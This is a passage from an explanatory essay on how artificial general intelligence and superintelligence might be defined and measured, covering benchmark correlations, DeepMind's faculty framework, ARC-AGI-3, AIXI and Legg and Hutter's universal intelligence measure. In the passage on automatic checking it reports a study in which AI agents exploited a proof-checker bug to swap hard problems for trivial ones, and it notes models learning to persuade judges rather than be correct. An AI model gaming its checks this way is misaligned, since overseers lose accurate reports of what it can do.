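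In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from 2019 to 2025, and treated the models like people taking a set of tests. Eight of the benchmarks had enough data to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among the models. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one combination captured 90% of the variation among 19 models. It would have captured about 20% if the five sets of scores had been unrelated. Among people, one combination usually captures 40–60% of the variation.

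Much of that 90% may come from progress over time. Newer models generally score higher on every benchmark, so mixing old and new models will produce strong correlations between scores. Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The common factor captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to build models specifically for reasoning. A second factor seemed to separate models good at long searches for an answer from models good at recalling many things.

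This could mean that AI systems are becoming more specialised, but the evidence is weak. The later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the second factor statistically.

Even a strong common factor would not show that a model is AGI. The factor describes how models differ from one another, so a group of models that were all far below human level could have one. The five benchmarks also don't test whether a model can remember something from last week. Krakauer's work is more relevant to how researchers report results. If newer models are specialising, a single total leaves out more about them than it did about the models of 2023.

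### Comparing AI with a sample of people

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a test that doesn't produce a total score. Their framework also has ten parts, but the list is different. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties at once.

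Testers would first give the AI system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent group should check them. A large sample of adults, representative of those who have at least finished secondary school, would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers would work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. If a system scored in the 95th percentile for nine faculties but the 2nd for memory, the results would show that weakness.

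Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be, since (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. A system that just passed this standard would therefore have much more even abilities than most people in the sample.

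In another way, the standard is lower than the "Levels of AGI" scale's, because the sample is adults in general rather than people skilled at each task.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They want to test the whole system, including any software built into it, because customers use the whole system and developers often don't disclose how its parts work. A model that kept searchable notes from one day to the next might do well on their memory tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to treat the notes as a way around a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues admit that, oddly, their approach makes the same model more "intelligent" when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

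The framework is still a plan. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and it identifies large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them. DeepMind is working with academics on private replacements.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by performance, because high performance shows skill, which a developer can give a system with enough training data. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it needed.

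Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20,000. They are now equally skilled, but the first player is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition if neither had played anything similar before.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the tests, applies this idea in a set of small game worlds. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in spring 2026 that the best models scored below 1%, and that Chollet thought any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the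 levels.

This is good evidence that Astra learns quickly within the test. But the number of actions doesn't include what a player learned beforehand. People start with years of experience of objects and games, and a language model starts with more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Researchers have no agreed way to measure both kinds of experience in the same unit, which makes the full version of Chollet's definition very hard to apply. It also means Astra's result doesn't answer Joscha Bach's objection to how much models have to read before they can do anything.

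The game worlds are simpler than most real situations, too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that they are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of AGI, the ability to adapt efficiently to unfamiliar problems. He thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

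### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, chose ten practical tasks. At the end of 2024, they bet on how many of them AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence of general intelligence.

Two of the tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to answer questions about the plot and the characters' motives. Others are to write short biographies without inventing facts, write legal briefs without inventing cases, and learn almost any new video game within hours. A system also has to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert user, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. The remaining three are to write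 Pulitzer-standard books, write Oscar-standard screenplays, and make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help.

Only seven of the tasks don't require prize-winning work, so to complete eight, a system would have to succeed at least once at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Hardly anyone could do that, and the few who could would also have to write good legal briefs and large computer programs. Passing the test would therefore be strong evidence of generality, but a system could fail it and still be more general than any person alive.

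Around the time of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. In a comment quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on the website Physics Forums, he said it would be great to see whether Astra could make progress on them, but he did not report a trial of it.

There has been some progress on the mathematical task. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. That is a single proof, whereas the task requires a system to handle proofs from anywhere in the mathematical literature.

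### GPT-6 Astra against the tests

On 10 September 2026, a week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with these tests and several much older ones. It concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra did best on self-contained problems. Besides its ARC-AGI-3 result, it scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Its scores on practical work were lower, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves typing commands to a computer; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI itself reported the FrontierMath and practical-work scores.

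None of these benchmarks has a pass mark for AGI. Their averages also don't show how consistently a system completes a given task. A score of 72.6% could mean that Astra always completes about 73 tasks in 100 and never the other 27, or that it completes every task about 73% of the time. An employer could learn which tasks to give the first kind of system, but would have to check everything the second kind did. Burnell and colleagues warn that a model's results can vary wildly when it repeats the same complex task, so testers need to run each task several times and report the spread.

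For two of the older tests, the AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. One is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The other is the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it.

The society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. Older proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it has to do ordinary paid jobs. Astra would need a robot to attempt the coffee test, and the robot might then be the cause of a failure.

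The society also distinguishes between the achievements of different models. OpenAI attributes the proposed Navier–Stokes proof to an internal model more capable than Astra. Outside mathematicians still had to check the proof, and even if it were correct, it would not show that Astra could have found it. A company may have separate models that together can do almost everything without having built one general system.

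### Whether AGI already exists

People who think AGI has already arrived usually point to the breadth of what AI can do. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that today's models can also use other programs for tasks they are weak at. In February 2026, academics at the University of California San Diego argued that AI already had human-level general intelligence. Semafor reported that Mark Gubrud, the physicist who invented the term AGI, had also said by that spring that it was here.

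No person is good at everything. If a lawyer who can't do calculus has general intelligence, it seems unfair to deny it to a model because of a few weaknesses. But some of the models' weaknesses are in things that almost every adult can do.

The philosopher Edward Feser made a different objection to academics who claimed that AI had reached the human level. Briggs quotes him in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* as saying that they had no serious definition of intelligence and were relying on the Turing test, which cannot tell genuine intelligence from a clever simulation. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a model truly thinks, but it has little bearing on the companies' definitions, since a machine that only simulated intelligence could still outperform people at most economically valuable work.

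Other critics want evidence of particular abilities. Todd's main examples in early 2026 were long projects and learning from experience. He thought models were worse than almost anyone at managing work that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and couldn't learn from more than about a week's worth of context. He wrote this before Astra came out, so his assessment doesn't cover the newest models. He cares about the label because he fears that if people use "AGI" for today's models, they will underestimate what is coming. In his view, a system that can do nearly everything a person can would be like a new supply of workers, and would affect the economy much more than a tool that makes existing workers faster.

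Goertzel sees originality as the missing ability, and told Musser that current systems lack a creative spark. Originality is harder to test because judges have to agree on what is both new and good, and Burnell and colleagues left out creativity as a separate faculty for roughly that reason. It is also a lot to require of AGI if the standard is the median person, who has never made an original discovery. Continual learning is a better requirement. Nearly every adult can do it, most jobs depend on it, and the book that popularised the term AGI included the ability to learn new kinds of problem in its definition.

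Some of the disagreement is only about words. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses "competent AGI" to mean a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, and says this stage is now arriving. On the DeepMind scale, "Competent AGI" means matching the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks. Forrester's version would also fall short of the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires a highly autonomous system.

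Aguilera Briones tried to show how much the answer to whether current models are AGI depends on the definition. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the "Levels of AGI" scale, the ten-domain score and Chollet's definition, and there wasn't enough evidence about jobs to judge it under an economic definition like OpenAI's. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so other people might reach different conclusions, and newer models could change some of the results. Better models alone would not make the definitions agree, because task performance, a set of human-like abilities and speed of learning are different things.

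## Why human level need not be the limit

A system that passed every test of human-level ability might still keep improving. Shah and colleagues based Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan partly on the assumption that AI would keep improving past human level. They call this "no human ceiling" and apply it to one task at a time.

The assumption affects how Shah and colleagues plan to supervise AI. Because people can't reliably check work that is beyond them, the team wants AI systems to help with the checking, and expects AI eventually to do most of the thinking in safety research. Preparing for systems that surpass people will waste some effort if they never arrive, but failing to prepare could cause severe harm if they do. A safety planner can therefore reasonably adopt the assumption on weaker evidence than a forecaster would need.

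### The argument in DeepMind's safety paper

Shah and colleagues make three claims, and the evidence gets weaker from one to the next.

AI already beats the best people at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, so human ability is not a limit on every task. But each of these tasks has fixed rules or a measurable right answer, so success at them is weaker evidence that AI could surpass people at something like running a company.

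Shah and colleagues also claim that AI is becoming more general. IBM's 1990s computer Deep Blue could only play chess. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, and later models added programming and images. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, reached the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming questions and beat people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. Shah and colleagues extrapolate from this trend that AI will become superhuman at more and more tasks.

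The extrapolation draws on both narrow and general systems. Most of the superhuman systems they cited were narrow, and they acknowledged that general systems were still well below experts on many tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, has since solved nearly all the problems on the hardest level of FrontierMath, so the extrapolation looks more plausible now than it did in 2025, at least for mathematics.

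Finally, they say they know of no principled reason why AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable people. Their main evidence, which they call "somewhat anecdotal", is that they have looked for such a reason and not found one. They accept that one may exist. They don't describe how they searched, so it is hard to say how strong this evidence is.

Superhuman systems often work differently from human minds, so human limits may not apply to them. So far, AI has also become more capable as developers have used more compute, and they can probably keep adding compute for some years. That trend could flatten, but there is no obvious reason why it would do so just where AI matches the best people, unless something ties machines' abilities to those of their makers.

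### The limits on brains

Most of the known limits on human thought come from biology. An adult brain is about 1.3 litres, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy the body needs at rest, and for most of human history people had to hunt or gather the food to supply it.

A company that wants a larger computer can construct a larger building to house it. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains. This doesn't mean it does five million times as much thinking, but no brain could use that much power.

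Natural selection also favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and have children, rather than brains that were as intelligent as possible, and it could only modify what was already there. The human eye, for example, has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and have to leave through a gap in them. Unlike evolution, an engineer could start again with a better layout. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, and that they started one because they were the first species able to.

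Brains are also slow. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates how much faster a machine could be. The fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second. If a computer needed 1,000 sequential transistor steps to do the work of one neural spike, then at a billion steps a second it could do the work of a million spikes in sequence every second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron.

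The figure is meant to show what current hardware makes physically possible, not to forecast. It covers only how a signal is passed on. According to If Anyone Builds It, there is no known agreed estimate for the work a neuron does in "deciding" whether to fire. Today's language models have a far smaller advantage, because every word takes billions of calculations and the chips spend much of their time moving data. A model that writes 100 words a second is about 40 times as fast as a person who speaks 150 words a minute.

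Some biological limits may be useful. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people can think far more than they can say, so they have to compress what they know into ideas and model what others are thinking. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of raw data might never need to learn to do this. Training on human writing seems to give models many human ideas anyway, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

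The biological argument rules out one possible reason intelligence would stop at the human level, but it doesn't show that engineers know how to build something better than a brain.

### What software can do that brains cannot

An AI system is software, so its owners can copy it exactly and run it on any computer that is powerful enough. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that follow from this and grow as computers improve.

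One reason is speed and memory. A language model can process several books in seconds and hold much more in its working memory than a person can. Extra hardware can make it run faster or let it pursue many lines of thought at once.

Copying an AI system reproduces what it has learned as well as its code. A hospital network that needed 200 specialists could train one and make 199 copies, then switch some of them off when demand fell. But the copies would share the same faults, so all 200 would probably make the same mistakes.

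Copies could also learn from one another's experience. If 1,000 of them each spent a day on different problems, the developer could average the resulting parameter changes and apply the average to every copy. People can pass on their knowledge only slowly, mostly through language. Yampolskiy adds that each person can master only a few fields, and nobody can combine several people's skills in one head, whereas one AI system could in principle have them all.

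This last advantage is still mostly hypothetical, since developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed once it is in use. Shared records also have limits. Genewein and colleagues warn that a system can't always learn to make decisions by observing someone else's. For example, a doctor's notes may show which drug the doctor chose but leave out something about the patient's manner that prompted the choice.

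### A hundred million human-level workers

These advantages could matter even if individual models never got past human level. In the first version of their paper, from June 2026, Genewein and colleagues imagine that model quality stops improving at AGI but effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. If developers could run only 1,000 instances at first, they could run 10,000 after one year and 100 million after five. They could also use that fifth-year compute to run one million instances, each a hundred times faster.

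The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Any of the three factors behind the tenfold figure could slow, but growth could also be faster. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill that the AI "population" could grow 25-fold a year. The table applies each rate to the same 1,000 instances.

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth | Instances after five years |
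|---|---|---|
| Better chips only | 1.5 times | About 7,600 |
| Better chips and higher spending | 3.75 times | About 740,000 |
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 10 times | 100 million |
| Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate | 25 times | About 9.8 billion |

Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems amounted to superintelligence. Measured in hours of work, this is clearly right. To count as superintelligence by their definition, a system must outperform roughly 50,000 experts working for ten years. Those experts would put in 500,000 years of work, which 100 million instances would match in less than two days.

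More working hours don't always produce proportionally more results, because some steps in a project can't start until others have finished. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *N* workers can speed up the whole project by a factor of at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*), a rule known as Amdahl's law. When 5% of the work is sequential, even 100 million workers can't finish more than 20 times as fast as one.

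Faster workers help more than extra workers with sequential thinking, but they can't shorten the time an experiment takes to run. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for cells to grow. Workers who think a hundred times faster would cut the thinking to about 33 days, but the project would still take more than a year.

Having many minds work on a problem helps most when it needs many attempts and the right answer is easy to recognise. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But identical copies may all fail in the same way, so their attempts may not be independent. And if no human-level mind could have the necessary idea, the chance of success would be zero however many minds tried.

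Groups of people can do things that no individual could, but they don't always outperform the best individual. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. But companies regularly design and build airliners, which no individual could do, by dividing up the work. Groups of AI systems might divide work better than people do, because a manager that could talk to every worker at once would need fewer layers of hierarchy. Genewein and colleagues don't know how the intelligence of such a group would grow with its size, or whether copies of one model would be varied enough to benefit from specialising.

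Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Yampolskiy summarises as a faster human, a group of humans, and a mind that does what humans can't. The 1,000-instance example makes the first two plausible even if the models don't improve further, but it gives much less reason to expect the third. That may not matter to an employer or a rival company, since a system that produced a century of ordinary research in a year would have exceeded any human limit on output.

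### Kevin Kelly and the single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea of superintelligence in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but that doesn't make squirrels smarter than people overall. Kelly also saw no evidence that intelligence could grow without limit, and asked how anyone knew that people weren't already at the maximum.

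One system can still be better than another even if no single scale measures intelligence. Suppose a person scores 5, 7 and 6 on three abilities and an AI system scores 9, 8 and 7. The AI scores higher overall however the abilities are weighted. If it scored 9, 8 and 2 instead, which of them scored higher would depend on the weights, and Kelly's objection would hold. Current models look more like the second case. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing AI with the best person one task at a time.

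Even if Kelly is right that intelligence has a limit, that limit could be far above the human level. He asks whether people are at the maximum, and in some tasks, such as chess, they are not, because machines play far better than the best human players.

Yampolskiy agrees with Kelly that human intelligence isn't general, but he concludes that intelligence could therefore exceed the human level. He quotes examples from Chollet's 2019 paper on measuring intelligence. People are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads and at thinking in four dimensions. When asked to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. Programs can also predict someone's age, sex and smoking status from a picture of the retina, which Yampolskiy counts among the things that people can't learn to do.

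### François Chollet and the role of circumstances

Chollet made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on its situation, including a body, an environment and a culture. A child who grows up without human contact doesn't develop normal human abilities, despite having a human brain. Most people with exceptionally high IQs never make an exceptional discovery, and those who do rely on tools and ideas that others built up over centuries. On this view, a better brain may achieve little if everything around it stays the same.

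This is a good argument against expecting a superintelligent program to achieve anything it likes from inside a sealed box. It is a less persuasive argument for a ceiling at human level, because AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers can give them laboratories, software and other AI systems to work with.

Differences between brains matter even when the surroundings are similar. In the 1930s two American psychologists, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg, raised a young chimpanzee alongside their infant son for nine months. The chimpanzee learned many household habits but never learned to speak. If the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's can matter that much in the same home, a further difference beyond the human brain could matter too.

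In a passage Yampolskiy quotes from the 2019 paper, Chollet writes that there is no a priori reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, and that people may build systems that generalise better than they do. In his 2017 essay, he mainly argued against the idea of runaway self-improvement.

### David Deutsch and universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch doubts that machines could be fundamentally smarter than people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other being could. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer with enough time and memory can run any program that another computer can. In his view, an AI could differ from a person only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to improve their own.

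Even if Deutsch is right, the qualification about time and memory is a large one. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every calculation in a language model. If the model needed a trillion calculations for each word, and the person did one a second, the first word would take about 32,000 years. Yampolskiy similarly argues that no human could learn a task that would take more than 120 years to learn at human speed, although a fast computer might learn it in seconds.

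It is also doubtful that universal computation implies universal understanding. The person with the pencil could produce the model's answer without understanding it. Yampolskiy borrows a thought experiment from LeCun in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its roughly one million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the visual information still reaches the brain, but LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain has a built-in assumption that neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the image. A mind without that assumption could learn the scrambled pattern as easily as the normal one.

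Deutsch's followers could answer that vision isn't explanation, and that a scientist could work out how the fibres had been rearranged. That would preserve his claim about what people can understand, but people would still do worse at the task itself, which is what Shah and colleagues mean by a ceiling.

### Models that learn from human text

Training data could tie AI's abilities to people's. In pretraining, a model scores best by predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes, so a perfect predictor of student essays would write like a student. Such a model might know more than any one person, because it has learned from millions of writers, but still not produce better ideas than theirs.

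In games, self-play lets a system improve without relying on human examples. The first AlphaGo learned from games between human players, but Shah and colleagues note that later versions reached superhuman strength purely by playing against themselves. In these systems, a neural network suggests promising moves and a search program looks ahead to find the best ones. The developers then train the network to choose those moves without searching, so the next search starts with better suggestions. The rules of the game determine who won, so the system's play doesn't have to be judged against human play.

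Reinforcement learning can train language models on problems where a computer can check the answer. A program can pass its tests even if no person could have written it, so the model's ability is limited by the quality of the checking. When people judge the answers, human ability may again be a limit, because the model may learn what convinces the judge rather than what is true.

Automatic checking can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. This would have raised their scores without improving their mathematics. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

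Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a deeper version of the worry, called the "abstraction barrier". Models learn concepts such as force from people who worked them out by observing and testing the world. Lerchner hypothesizes that a model can recombine these concepts but can't discover new basic ones by computation alone. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity.

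The abstraction barrier is the kind of principled reason for AI to stop at human level that Shah and colleagues looked for in 2025. Three people worked on both that paper and the one by Genewein and colleagues. But the barrier is only a hypothesis, and Genewein and colleagues still expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. Even if the barrier held for individual models, large groups of them might exceed human level through speed and numbers.

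The example of the pre-Newtonian model is also rather unfair to AI. People needed more than two centuries, new mathematics and many experiments to get from Newton's physics to general relativity, and hardly any individual contributed a new basic concept. A fairer test would give a community of AI systems its own instruments and plenty of time to use them.

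## Whether intelligence has a mathematical maximum

Intelligence could have a maximum even if nothing holds AI at the human level. Whether it does depends on how people measure it. The best-known formal measure comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). The paper draws on experts' informal definitions for the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

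### The universal intelligence measure

In this framework, an agent takes actions, and an environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. The agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment could be a game, an exam or a job, as long as success brings reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

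- Υ (upsilon) is the score, and π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Environments can involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is always between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
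- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses one head has an expected total reward of V = 0.5. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that agent gets only 0.18. An agent that guessed two heads from the start would get 0.81, and one that had to discover the bias would probably score between the two.

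Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it gives 58 when k is 5, which hardly anyone would expect. Under these weights, an agent that favors simple explanations will do better on average.

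A narrow system scores badly however good it is at its task. Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that a very basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats them, would score higher than Deep Blue.

### Why there is a top score

No agent can score more than 1, because its reward in each environment is at most 1 and the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. To see why the weights have this limit, suppose you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular K-bit program is 2^(−K). No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so one sequence of tosses can't produce two of them, and their chances can't total more than 100%.

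The top score is below 1 because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out. No agent scores zero either, because other environments give the maximum reward whatever it does.

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. What Genewein and colleagues call Universal AI is based on this agent. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of environments that predicted the observation and lower the rest. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the environments that remain possible. No agent can score higher on the measure, because AIXI maximises the same weighted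 average that the formula calculates.

AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note after each "yes" and keeps it after each "no". Any intelligent agent would say "yes" by the thirteenth note, but the man shoots anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent agent that hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Genewein and colleagues claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average, given these weights.

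No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. Finding the shortest program that does something means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Even if the values of K were known, working through all possible futures would take far too long.

AIXI also can't consider a world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI itself isn't computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory allows such agents to reason about one another.

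### A calculation with three environments

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show how the measure works.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0.2 + ⅛ × 0 = 0.55. Agent B scores ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.8 + ⅛ × 0.9, which is about 0.51. An agent that earned the full reward in all three environments would score 0.875, the maximum.

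Sometimes no agent can earn the full reward in every environment. Suppose environment 1 gives a reward only if the first move is "left" and environment 2 gives one only if it is "right". An agent can't tell which environment it is in before it moves, so the best it can do is go left and earn ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. AIXI would also go left, since environment 1 is more probable.

Agent A scores higher although it fails completely in environment 3 and nearly fails in environment 2. Many people would call B the more general agent. If the weights were 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 instead, B would score 0.70 and A only 0.175, even though the agents' behavior and the maximum of 0.875 would stay the same.

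### Who chooses the weights

The weights depend on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so an environment that is simple for one reference machine may be complex for another.

Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program. If the translator is *c* bits long, switching machines adds at most *c* bits to an environment's complexity and so reduces its weight by a factor of at most 2^c. In the three-environment example, no weight changed by more than a factor of 4, which corresponds to two bits. A 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

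The choice of reference machine matters little for prediction. Someone who predicts tomorrow's weather will see the actual weather even if the prediction was wrong, so a bad starting assumption gets weaker as evidence comes in. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct a bad assumption. Leike and Hutter use this to design reference machines that make AIXI behave absurdly.

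In Leike and Hutter's main example, AIXI starts out almost certain that breaking some arbitrary rule will mean no reward ever again. Suppose it is 99% sure of this and expects a reward of 0.3 if it follows the rule. Breaking the rule is worth at most 0.01, so it obeys. Since it never breaks the rule, it never gets evidence against the threat and stays 99% sure. They show that a starting assumption of this kind could make AIXI predict only a third of the symbols in a sequence of 0s and 1s correctly, when tossing a coin would get half right.

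*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a case in which a computable version of AIXI, with limits on running time and program length, never takes any action.

Leike and Hutter also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. They put nearly all the weight on an environment that permanently punishes an agent for making AIXI's first move and permanently rewards it for making any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that starts differently scores close to 1. With other weights, they can bring an agent that does nothing as close to the top score as they like. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

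Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a machine that is the natural choice. One attempt to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another ended in a proof that no stable ranking of this kind exists. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose the standard.

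AIXI's behaviour is easier to fix than the measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests making it explore more, for instance by Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if it were the real one. An agent that sometimes broke the rule would discover if the threat was false, but breaking it is risky because the threat is real in some environments.

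Other critics question whether simplicity should set the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights don't match what people care about. A task that takes at least 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than one in 10³⁰, and any realistic description of medicine would be much longer. An agent could learn to cure every disease and barely improve its score. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to tasks of human interest, but warn that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the guarantees that make AIXI interesting.

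In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) takes the reference-machine problem as a sign of a deeper mistake. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so he thinks it makes no sense to call a program intelligent by itself. He compares doing so to Descartes' view that the mind is separate from the body, and proposes measuring the behaviour of the whole physical system instead.

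Bennett still finds a maximum. Among the rules that fit everything a system has seen so far, he selects the one that leaves the most possibilities open, rather than the shortest. He proves that this is the most efficient way to learn if every task is equally likely. But treating tasks as equally likely is also a choice of weights, so his limit depends on human choices more than he claims. He adds that no real system could reach this limit, since doing so would require an unlimited vocabulary for describing the world.

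### Why no program can learn everything

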